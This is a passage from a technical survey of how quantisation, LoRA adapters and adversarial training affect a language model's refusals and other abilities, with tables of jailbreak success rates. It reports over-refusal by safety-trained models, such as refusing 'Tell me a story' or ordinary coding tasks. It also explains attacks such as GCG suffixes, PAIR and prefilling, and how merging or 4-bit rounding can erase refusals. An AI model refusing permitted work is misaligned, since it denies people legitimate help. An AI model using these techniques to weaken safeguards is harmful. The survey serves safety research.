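For the 8-billion-parameter example model and a text of 2,048 tokens, the stored bits would take about 1 MB per layer, compared with 17 MB for the layer input that gradient checkpointing stores. However, the two current states might need 32-bit storage, because FP16 can represent every multiple of 1/512 only up to 4, and BF16 only up to 0.5.

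Zhang and colleagues trained small models from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a six-block image classifier gave these results:

| Model | Peak memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1,571 MB | 88.15% |
| RevViT | 573 MB | 86.22% |
| BDIA-transformer | 693 MB | 89.10% |

Without rounding or inversion, the BDIA model scored 89.12%, so exact reversibility reduced accuracy very little. Zhang and colleagues attribute the BDIA model's advantage over the ordinary model to the random values of γ, which make the training data harder to memorise. They also tested a translation model with six encoder blocks and six decoder blocks, and a 12-block GPT-2 trained on 0.05% of a web-text dataset to encourage memorisation.

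This method would keep a pretrained model's architecture, and with γ at 0 only the rounding of activations would change its behaviour. But fine-tuning would use γ = ±0.5, which would disturb the model from the start except where two successive blocks make the same change to the state. Zhang and colleagues found that a normally trained image classifier was much more sensitive to nonzero values of γ than the BDIA version. Fine-tuning a chat model this way might therefore begin by repairing damage, much as with other reversible conversions.

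### QLoRA starts from a different model

A LoRA adapter contributes nothing at first, so a QLoRA run preserves the 4-bit model as its starting point rather than the original. If Q is the compressed version of a weight matrix W, every layer begins with an error of Q − W. For weights that follow a bell curve, a typical error in QLoRA's 4-bit format is a little under a tenth of the size of a typical weight.

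Some methods choose the adapter's starting values to offset this error. LoftQ looks for a compressed matrix Q and an adapter BA whose sum is as close as possible to W:

1. It rounds W to get Q.
2. It finds the r strongest directions in the error W − Q with a singular value decomposition and puts them into BA.
3. It rounds W − BA to get a new Q, and repeats the last two steps a few times.

Training then begins from Q + BA, which is closer to W than Q alone. If the rounding errors were purely random, a rank-16 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix could remove only about 1.6% of the squared error, because random errors spread over all 4,096 directions. The correction removes more if its rank is higher or the errors have a pattern. Having weights closer to W doesn't guarantee the same refusals, because the calculation treats all the weights in a matrix as equally important.

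A mismatch can also arise after training if a developer attaches the adapter to the original 16-bit weights. The adapter was trained with Q and may have learned to correct some of Q's errors. It still applies those corrections to the original weights, which don't have the errors. Refusal test results for the compressed model with its adapter therefore may not hold for the original model with the same adapter.

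### Merging can erase small changes

When a developer merges a LoRA adapter into a model stored in BF16, each merged weight is rounded to the nearest value BF16 can represent. Near 0.02, those values are about 0.00012 apart. If a stored weight is 0.02002, a change of 0.00005 is less than half a step, so the merged weight rounds back to 0.02002 and the change is lost. A change of 0.00007 rounds up to a full step of 0.00012, almost twice the intended amount.

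These rounding errors don't necessarily cancel out over many weights, because each original weight is already a BF16 value and any change smaller than half the gap to the next value is lost. Suppose the entries of A are about 0.01, those of B are about 0.0005, the rank is 16 and α/r is 1. If the signs are random, a typical merged change is about 0.00002. Rounding to BF16 would erase changes of that size on weights larger than about 0.008 and keep them, with some distortion, on smaller ones.

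Keeping the adapter in a separate file avoids the problem, and saving the merged model in FP32 makes it negligible. At this scale, FP16's steps are one-eighth the size of BF16's. Doing the addition in 32 bits doesn't help if the developer then saves the result in BF16.

The loss can be much larger if the merged model is compressed back to 4 bits. In a block of weights whose largest absolute value is 0.08, QLoRA's format can store 0.045, and the neighbouring values are about 0.035 and 0.058. Merging a change of 0.0001 into the expanded 4-bit weight and compressing it again would restore 0.045. Across a whole model, this could remove almost everything a small adapter had taught, including refusals. Merging into the original 16-bit weights before compressing is safer, because those weights are spread throughout the gaps between the 4-bit values, so even a small change pushes some of them across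 a rounding boundary.

*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites evidence that quantisation can restore up to 83% of the information removed by unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. The same rounding effect probably explains this, because if unlearning moved a weight only slightly, its old and new values can round to the same 4-bit number.

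### Does 4-bit rounding weaken refusals?

Even without fine-tuning, quantisation can raise or lower how often a model refuses. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies in two tests. In the forced start, each model received 562 harmful requests, each followed by the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which the model could continue or stop. In the free start, each model answered 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past refusals. The table shows the percentage-point change in answers that another language model judged harmful or compliant.

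| Test | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 changes were statistically significant. Based on human labels, Qwen2.5-3B's increase was 19.4 points, with a wide uncertainty range (6.0 to 33.4). Llama-3.2-3B's drop may not be an improvement in safety, because the 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

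Kaya then tested whether any error of the same size would have the same effect. Randomly shuffled errors moved the results by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed the estimated shift, and scaling the error changed the shift almost in proportion. Half the real error was enough to lower Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 5.8 points, while barely changing the probabilities it gave to ordinary text. The outcome therefore depends on which weights move and in which direction, and can't be predicted from the number of bits or a general quality score.

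This could explain why earlier audits disagree. In one that Kaya cites, some compressed versions changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, while versions in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, changed them by at most three. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which proposes a way to compare how models internally recognise danger, also cites evidence that moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness. Kaya's study tested three small models, and its main 4-bit format spaces its levels evenly, unlike QLoRA's, so the exact shifts may differ for larger models or QLoRA.

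Counting the prompts whose judged label changes can mislead an evaluator who is comparing a model with a compressed or converted copy. In the forced-start test, the label changed for 3% to 10% of prompts even with 8-bit copies, whose overall rates did not differ measurably from the originals'. The evaluator should therefore look for a change in the overall rate and use a nearly identical copy, such as an 8-bit one, as a control.

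### Fine-tuning a compressed model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested four quantisation methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. Three of the methods also fine-tune the model, here on ten harmless dialogues. Before compression, harmful requests succeeded 0.3% of the time with Llama and 9.2% with Gemma. Afterwards, the rates were:

| Method | Llama, 8-bit | Llama, 4-bit | Gemma, 8-bit | Gemma, 4-bit |
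|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 23.7% | 25.3% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 37.1% | 39.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that quantisation damages safety and that QLoRA damages it the most. Their results support the claim about QLoRA better than the claim about quantisation in general. Rounding to 8 bits introduces much smaller errors than rounding to 4, yet the 8-bit models were almost as unsafe, with differences of at most 2.3 points. This suggests that fine-tuning caused most of the damage. The comparison does not include a LoRA run on the same ten dialogues with uncompressed weights, which would have separated the effect of fine-tuning from that of quantisation.

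The fourth method, AWQ, involves no fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tested it with an attack that makes the model's choice of words more random. With 4-bit weights, the attack's success rate rose from 29.8% to 42.4% for Llama and from 9.4% to 17.9% for Gemma. Comparing Llama's 42.4% with its original 0.3% would greatly exaggerate the effect of compression, because the rate under this attack was already 29.8% before compression.

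*Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026), a short paper with initial results, compares quantised and full-precision versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same fine-tuning. Le trained LoRA adapters on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. Harmful requests then succeeded 89.42% of the time with the full-precision model and 83.65% with the version quantised with GPTQ. Quantisation did not make the damage worse here, but both rates were so high that there was little room for a difference, and Le gives no rates from before fine-tuning.

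### Repairing the safeguards

Le also tested SafeLoRA, which limits the adapter's changes to directions associated with earlier safety training. It derives these directions from the uncompressed chat model and its base model. SafeLoRA reduced the success rate to 0.19% for both the full-precision and the compressed model. Summary quality, measured by word overlap with reference summaries, rose from 41.23 to 45.20 at full precision and fell from 44.39 to 44.07 with GPTQ. In this one experiment, directions derived from uncompressed weights still worked on the compressed model.

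Chen and colleagues propose Q-resafe, a repair method that uses the original model to help build a set of preferred and rejected answers, then trains the compressed model to favour the preferred ones. It changes only the weights that seem most important for safety, to leave other abilities intact. They report that this restores safety to the level of the original model. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* objects that the method needs extra curated data and stores some weights at higher precision than others, which gives up part of the efficiency gain. The paper proposes making safety part of the objective when the model is first compressed.

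*Q-realign* (2026) also repairs safety during compression, but for models that have lost some of it through fine-tuning. It learns quantisation settings for each layer that restore the separation between harmful and harmless requests in the model's activations. The paper reports repairing a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model within 40 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The repair happens during a compression step that many developers carry out anyway, so they don't have to repeat the fine-tuning.

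## Does safety training with adapters keep a model's other abilities?

Training a model to refuse can damage its other abilities, even when training starts from an exact copy of the model, because it changes weights that those abilities also depend on. Two studies from 2025 tested whether LoRA limits this damage. Both trained models on refusals, so they provide direct evidence about safety training.

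### The safety tax

The safety tax is the loss of other abilities caused by safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) measures it as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, and a higher score counts as no tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also counts losses in coding, conversation and other general abilities. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces an older name, "alignment tax", to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues.

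Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the newer name in *Safety Tax*, a study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. They fully fine-tuned s1.1-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful requests for five epochs. They used two datasets, DirectRefusal, in which every response is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, in which responses begin with long reasoning. The table shows accuracy on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (very hard science questions) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems), and how often the model gave harmful answers to harmful questions.

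| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points, more than the 22.6 points that reasoning training had added. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so its scores are rough, but the drop on MATH-500 is far too large to be chance. Ten minutes of training on eight GPUs was enough to cause this damage.

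SafeChain lowered accuracy less than DirectRefusal did, but it also left the model much less safe than DirectRefusal did. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. DirectRefusal lowered their GPQA scores by about 15 points each. SafeChain lowered one model's score by only a point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered the other model's score by eight points without making it safer, as harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

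### LoRA on reasoning models

Huang and colleagues updated every weight. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether training only a LoRA adapter on the same kind of data would reduce the tax. They used two models based on Qwen, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and one based on Llama, with 8 billion. All three were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were smaller models trained to imitate its worked answers.

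All three models learned refusals from DirectRefusal. Full fine-tuning ran for five epochs and LoRA for ten. LoRA used rank-1 adapters on only the feed-forward blocks. For the largest model, full fine-tuning used eight GPUs and LoRA used four. Xue and Mirzasoleiman saved and tested the model after every epoch so they could compare whole training runs.

The study measured safety with StrongREJECT, a set of 310 requests that violate common usage policies, and with BeaverTails, which covers 14 categories of harm. Another language model judged the answers. The study measured reasoning with AIME, GPQA and two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. For each question, it sampled eight answers and averaged the results.

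Full fine-tuning made all three models much safer on both safety tests but clearly worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe on both tests, while their reasoning stayed close to the original. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on the reasoning tests. Small losses remained, mainly for the 14-billion-parameter model on AIME and programming and for the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME.

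A model can score lower on a benchmark because it refuses tasks it can still do. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that the fully fine-tuned models often refused ordinary programming tasks. The standard test software hid these refusals by starting each answer with a sentence introducing a Python script, which pushed the model into writing code, so Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence. Some of the safety tax is therefore excessive refusal, which further training might correct more easily than a real loss of skill.

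### How small the adapter can be

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the adapter's rank and placement on the 14-billion-parameter model. Rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on AIME and came close to the best on GPQA. Adding adapters to the attention blocks brought no clear benefit.

In this model's feed-forward block, two matrices (the gate and up projections) expand each token's list of numbers, and a third (the down projection) shrinks it again. An adapter on the up projection alone did as well as adapters on all three, and better on the programming tests. Adapters on only the gate or only the down projection did worse.

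The choice of layers also mattered. Adapting only layers 17 to 32 of the model's 48 worked as well as adapting all of them on AIME and GPQA, and nearly as well on programming. Adapting 16 earlier or later layers instead gave a noticeably worse balance. Previous research had found the clearest internal signals of harmfulness in the middle layers.

The smallest successful adapter, at rank 1 on the up projections of 16 layers, has about 300,000 parameters, or 0.002% of the model. Making the adapter this small saves little memory, because even a rank-16 adapter is tiny next to the frozen weights. The reason to choose a very low rank would be that it might preserve more of the model's other abilities.

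### Why a few directions might be enough

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation is that full fine-tuning changes weights in many more directions than refusals need. They measured the change it made to each matrix by its stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

The singular values σ measure how strong the change is in each of its separate directions, and σ₁ is the largest. A change with four equally strong directions has a stable rank of 4. If the strengths are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the ordinary rank is still 4, but the stable rank is only 1.03 because one direction dominates. In most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, the changes from full fine-tuning had a stable rank of about 40 to 100. Yet earlier studies had found that a single direction in a model's activations can largely control whether it refuses.

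They then analysed a simplified model that multiplies its input by one matrix. The model first learns a base task, representing reasoning, and then a new task, representing refusal. Each task's inputs carry a signal in the task's own directions and a little noise in all other directions.

In this model, full fine-tuning eventually erases everything learned from the base task. The new task's inputs contain some noise in the directions that the base task uses, and the base task's weights turn this noise into errors. Training can eliminate these errors only by shrinking those weights to zero.

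LoRA can make only r changes of direction. It spends them first on learning the new task, and uses any left over to delete the base task's strongest directions, because these pass on the most noise. If the new task needs fewer than r directions, the damage to the base task has an upper limit:

base-task loss ≤ C · Δ / d

Here Δ is the excess rank, r minus the rank the new task needs, and d is the intrinsic dimension, the stable rank of the base task's matrix. C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, so a loss of C means nothing useful remains. The full formula also has a small term that vanishes as the noise weakens.

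The limit follows from how LoRA uses its spare rank. The strongest direction accounts for 1/d of the base task, so deleting Δ directions removes at most Δ/d of it. Suppose refusals need rank 1 and the trainer chooses rank 8, an excess of 7. The table gives the resulting limit for the three intrinsic dimensions in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's simulations.

| Intrinsic dimension of the base task | Limit with an excess of 1 | Limit with an excess of 7 |
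|---|---|---|
| 118.5 | 0.8% of C | 5.9% of C |
| 15.5 | 6.5% of C | 45% of C |
| 1.2 | 83% of C | 583% of C |

The last entry sets no practical limit, since losing the whole base task is a loss of only about 100% of C. In the simulations, no rank worked well for both tasks when the dimension was 1.2. Only a narrow range of ranks worked well for both at 15.5, and a wide range did at 118.5.

Too low a rank also causes problems. If the new task has an intrinsic dimension of 10, a rank-1 adapter leaves at least 90% of the task's loss. A simple habit of refusing may need only one direction, but answering a student's chemistry question while declining a similar one from somebody planning an attack might need more.

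### Where the theory is weak

The theory depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the model has a single linear layer, that the two tasks use directions at right angles to each other, and that the noise in each task is much weaker than the signal in the other. The upper limit also requires the new task to be strong enough that LoRA learns all of it before deleting anything else. In real models, reasoning and refusal share many layers and probably many directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't measure the intrinsic dimension of either ability in a real model.

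The theory also compares models only after training has converged. In the simplified model, each task's directions change at a rate proportional to the square of the signal or noise in them. If the new task's signal is ten times as strong as its noise, the model learns the new task 100 times faster than it forgets the old one. By the time the error in the new task's weights has shrunk to 1%, full fine-tuning has reduced the base task's weights by only 4.5%, and the base-task loss is about 0.2% of C. Full fine-tuning that stopped there would have forgotten almost nothing, so the theory doesn't explain why a real run of five epochs does so much damage.

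Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested one prediction on a real model: LoRA should protect instruction following less well than multi-step reasoning, because instruction following is simpler. When they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, LoRA no longer offered a good balance between safety and performance on three language-understanding tests. This fits the theory, but the model is also much smaller than the other three, which could explain the result just as well.

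The study did not cover jailbreaks. Its results show that LoRA can teach a reasoning model to refuse plainly harmful requests, but not that those refusals would withstand an attack.

### LoRA on chat models

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained ordinary chat models on data that included about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses. They compared refusal training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Refusal training teaches the model to reproduce the safe response. DPO gives the model a safe and an unsafe response to each prompt and makes the safe one more probable relative to the unsafe one.

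Full fine-tuning used the safety data either alone or mixed with 12,000 general examples, a common way to protect other abilities. LoRA used only the safety data. The table shows the results for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Jailbreak success is the percentage of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak, a set of attacks not used in training.

| Training | Jailbreak success | MT-Bench (out of 10) | MMLU | MATH-500 |
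|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 7.43 | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Refusals, full, safety data only | 0.05% | 6.06 | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Refusals, full, mixed data | 15.3% | 7.10 | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| Refusals, LoRA | 0.45% | 7.31 | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| DPO, full, safety data only | 6.45% | 7.37 | 11.8% | 45.8% |
| DPO, full, mixed data | 21.2% | 7.45 | 55.0% | 47.4% |
| DPO, LoRA | 11.2% | 7.58 | 54.4% | 46.2% |

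Refusal training with LoRA lowered jailbreak success almost as much as full fine-tuning on safety data did, and it kept scores for other abilities within about a point of the original model's. Adding general data to full fine-tuning protected some abilities but cancelled most of the safety gain.

An MMLU score of 9.3% can't be due to lost knowledge alone, because guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Mou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it began with the right letter, and they saw these models refuse many harmless instructions. The nine-point rise with mixed data probably also reflects a change in how the model formats its answers rather than new knowledge.

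With DPO, LoRA again preserved other abilities, but full fine-tuning on safety data made the model safer than LoRA did. The same was true of the three other models in the study. Mou and colleagues found that DPO changed the weights much less than refusal training did, which would explain why it usually reduced other abilities less and improved safety less. LoRA's advantage in this study therefore depends on combining it with refusal training.

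Refusal training with LoRA had similar benefits for the other models but lowered some of their benchmark scores. The jailbreak success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 40.1% to 7.8% with LoRA, compared with 0.05% after full fine-tuning on safety data. The model's MATH-500 score fell by one point with LoRA and by almost 11 with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, Mistral-7B lost 3.5 points on MMLU and Qwen2.5-14B lost 3.8 points on MATH-500.

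In both studies, refusal training with LoRA preserved much more of the model's other abilities than ordinary full fine-tuning on the same data, but the results differ on when it works. Mou and colleagues had good results with four chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, so LoRA's poor results on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct can't be entirely because it is a chat model. Their 14-billion-parameter model did best at rank 16, not 1. In their tests, very low ranks tended to reduce general ability more, which is the opposite of what Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory predicts, although the effect was slight.

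Neither study reports how often the trained models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Mathematics and coding tests would miss this over-refusal.

### Do refusals occupy a separate part of the model?

Mou and colleagues attribute their results to the angle between the change in each weight matrix and the original matrix. They took the eight strongest input directions of each and calculated the similarity of every pair, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The largest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA makes its safety changes in a nearly separate subspace, where they don't interfere with other abilities.

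Xue and Mirzasoleiman made a similar comparison and also found that LoRA produced less overlap, but the difference was sometimes small. Removing the remaining overlap after training made the model less safe until they scaled up what was left of the adapter. The final balance between safety and other abilities improved on some tests but not on others.

Chance alone would also produce low similarity. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical similarity of about 0.016. A LoRA adapter can respond only to the directions in its matrix A, which starts out random, so some of the separation may come from LoRA's starting values rather than from safety. However, Mou and colleagues found higher similarity for adapters trained on finance and code, which started out random in the same way.

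The claim that the two parts don't interfere is also too strong. The original matrix responds to far more than its eight strongest directions, so an adapter can be perpendicular to those eight and still affect inputs that the model uses. A direct measurement on 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts is more convincing. LoRA changed the model's hidden states less than full fine-tuning did on the harmless prompts and more on the jailbreaks, even though it changed the weights more in most layers.

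### LoRA against full fine-tuning in general

The idea that LoRA protects old abilities predates these safety studies. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, not safety. They measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on these tests, while a rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9%. The LoRA model also learned less programming, and LoRA needed rank 256 to match full fine-tuning on that task.

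The pattern was weaker in mathematics. On the tests of forgetting, rank-256 LoRA scored 56.7% after 16 epochs and full fine-tuning scored 55.9%. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA balanced learning and forgetting better for programming, and full fine-tuning did so for mathematics. They also found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter.

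*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a report by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, disputed that LoRA has to learn less than full fine-tuning. In its experiments, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as it was applied to the feed-forward blocks and had enough parameters to hold the new information. The report did not measure forgetting.

Thinking Machines Lab's estimates suggest that a rank-1 adapter has ample room for refusals. A network can store about two bits per parameter, and a typical dataset contains about one bit per token. A thousand refusals of 100 tokens each would then contain about 100,000 bits, while even the 300,000-parameter adapter could hold 600,000. The lab also found that rank 1 was enough for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a model learns from whether its final answers are correct. Mathematical reasoning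 probably isn't a one-directional skill, so the success of rank 1 in safety training is only weak evidence that refusal is unusually simple.

The report's most important result for the safety studies is that the best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) found a similar ratio, about eight, when training a model to answer in German. A comparison that uses the same rate for both methods therefore trains the model much harder with full fine-tuning than with LoRA.

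Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, challenged the claim that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B on ordinary tasks at many learning rates and also tested checkpoints from partway through training. When they compared only the runs that learned best, LoRA forgot less, as Biderman and colleagues had found. But for every LoRA model, some fully fine-tuned model had learned at least as much and forgotten less, usually one trained at a lower learning rate. Higher LoRA ranks also tended to give a better balance between learning and forgetting.

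The advantage that Liu, Wang and Zhang found depended on using the same type of optimiser as in the model's original training. In the GPT-2 experiments, models trained with plain SGD forgot considerably more than those trained with Adam for the same amount of learning. LOMO, which does full fine-tuning in little more memory than LoRA needs, is based on SGD, so a team that chose it to update every weight might lose that advantage.

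Other 2026 results are mixed. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) taught new facts to a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that LoRA forgot about as much as full fine-tuning when both had learned the same amount. For example, the fully fine-tuned model forgot 21.4% of the MMLU answers it had known, and the LoRA model forgot 20.1%. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other parameter-efficient methods, and LoRA forgot the least in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the three exceptions, LoRA had an unusually high learning rate and forgot the most.

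*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained classifiers to detect unsafe prompts, which is closer to safety training but doesn't involve refusing. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA at learning rates chosen in advance. But LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its preset rate than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. A badly chosen learning rate can therefore also make LoRA look worse than it is.

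These findings weaken the case that low rank itself protected the models in the two safety studies. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both methods. By the tenfold rule, their LoRA runs were comparable to full fine-tuning at 0.000005, which they did not try. Mou and colleagues used a tenfold difference, with 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.00001 for LoRA, but they tested only one rate for each method. Their full fine-tuning for refusal on safety data also cut jailbreak success to 0.1% or less on all four models, further than LoRA did. A gentler full fine-tuning run might have given up a little of that safety and kept much more of the model's other abilities.

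To settle the question, a study would have to train models with both LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same refusals at several learning rates, then compare the other abilities of models that are equally safe. Until then, LoRA remains the sensible default for a team with little memory, since both studies found that it worked well on models of 7 billion parameters or more. A team that has enough memory for full fine-tuning should try a much lower learning rate before concluding that the safety tax is unavoidable.

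## How much cheaper does adversarial training become?

A model that has learned to refuse plainly harmful requests may still comply when somebody disguises them. Adversarial training can make it more resistant to disguised requests, but takes much more compute than ordinary refusal training because each update begins with a search for an attack. Adapters reduce the memory needed for the update but hardly speed up the search, so the largest savings have come from searches that use less compute.

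### Two nested loops

The inner loop searches for a change δ, to the model's input or its internal activations, that makes the model fail. The outer loop then updates the weights θ so that the model gives the right answer despite the change:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is the request, f is the model with weights θ, y is the answer the trainer wants and L is the loss. A limit on the size of δ stops the search from replacing the request altogether. With chat models, the search is usually targeted, meaning it looks for the δ that makes a particular harmful answer most likely.

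When δ can take any value within its limit, the standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. A forward pass computes the loss with the current δ.
2. A backward pass computes the gradient for δ. The weights stay as they are.
3. The software moves δ a little in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely, and shrinks δ if it exceeds the limit.

After k repetitions, the outer loop trains the model on the attacked request. Most methods also train on ordinary conversations, because otherwise the model can learn to refuse everything.

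### What one step costs

If the forward pass, backpropagating the error signal and computing the weight gradients each take one unit of computation, an inner step takes two units because it needs no weight gradients. If the outer update uses one attacked batch and one ordinary batch, it takes six units with full fine-tuning and four with LoRA.

| Inner steps | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
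| None | 6 | 4 | 33% |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| 8 | 22 | 20 | 9% |
| 10 | 26 | 24 | 8% |

LoRA saves as much memory in adversarial training as in ordinary fine-tuning. The software frees the activations after each inner step, so peak memory doesn't grow with the number of steps.

Freezing weights does little to reduce activation memory in adversarial training too, because the backward pass in the search for the perturbation δ has to reach δ whichever weights are frozen. Gradient checkpointing reduces this memory but adds a forward pass to every inner step. With LoRA and ten inner steps, it raises total compute from 24 units to 36.

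### From searching for words to perturbing embeddings

R2D2, an earlier method that later studies use as a baseline, trains on attacks made of real text. For each attack, it looks for a suffix, a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. A token can't change by a small amount, so the search algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to suggest replacements and then tests many of them. One attack takes 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes.

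Those counts come from *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024), which perturbed the token embeddings instead. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer. Embeddings can change by any amount, so PGD can follow the gradient directly. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also attributes the lower compute to the speed of this search.

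Xhonneux and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on all the linear layers of chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, stored the frozen weights in 4 bits and used ten inner attack steps. They tested two versions. CAT (continuous adversarial training) trains on both attacked requests and ordinary conversations. CAPO uses a preference loss that keeps the model close to the original, so it needs no ordinary conversations.

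| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to find one attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes in the whole training run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The paper highlights a 299-fold saving for CAPO, and the figures in its table work out to about 708-fold for CAT. CAT's total is too low to include a ten-step attack on every example, so most of its examples were presumably ordinary conversations.

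In these tests, training on perturbed embeddings often protected models against real attacks, even though a perturbed embedding usually matches no text that a user could type. PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr-7B trained with CAT and 40% of the time against the same model trained with R2D2. Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B remained vulnerable to PAIR when trained with CAT, but Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main evaluation. The evaluation used only 40 harmful requests, so one request changes a result by 2.5 percentage points.

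Robustness can also come from refusing too much. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story", apparently because its harmful training examples were also phrased as commands. Standard benchmarks such as MMLU did not detect this because they are usually run without the chat format in which the model had learned to refuse. Models trained with CAT and CAPO refused harmless requests far less often.

Xhonneux and colleagues also tried CAPO with a single inner step. It made models about as robust as ten steps did, with a slightly worse trade-off between robustness and usefulness. By the count above, this reduces the compute for a LoRA update from 24 units to six, a much larger reduction than the adapter itself provides.

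### Perturbing hidden states

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's hidden states. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue that deeper layers represent more abstract concepts, so attacks there may reach the causes of harmful behaviour more directly. They perturbed four layers at once, at the positions of the request but not the answer, and combined this with embedding attacks. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer.

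| Version | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | MMLU | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% | none |
| Refusal training without attacks | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% | 1 |
| Refusal training with both kinds of attack | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% | 9 |

Refusal training without attacks removed most of the vulnerability to GCG and prefilling at a ninth of the cost. Adding attacks to the training helped most against PAIR, which refusal training alone had made more successful, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points.

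On Llama-2-7B-chat, R2D2 used about 729 times as many passes as the LAT version but only about 36 times as many GPU hours. Pass counts don't account for how many passes a GPU can run in parallel, so they can greatly exaggerate the saving in time or money.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran each LAT experiment on a single A100 or H100 GPU in under 12 hours. Full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 112 GB before activations, at the standard 16 bytes per parameter. That is more than either GPU holds, so these runs must have used adapters or saved memory in some other way.

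### A smaller adapter and a smaller model to attack

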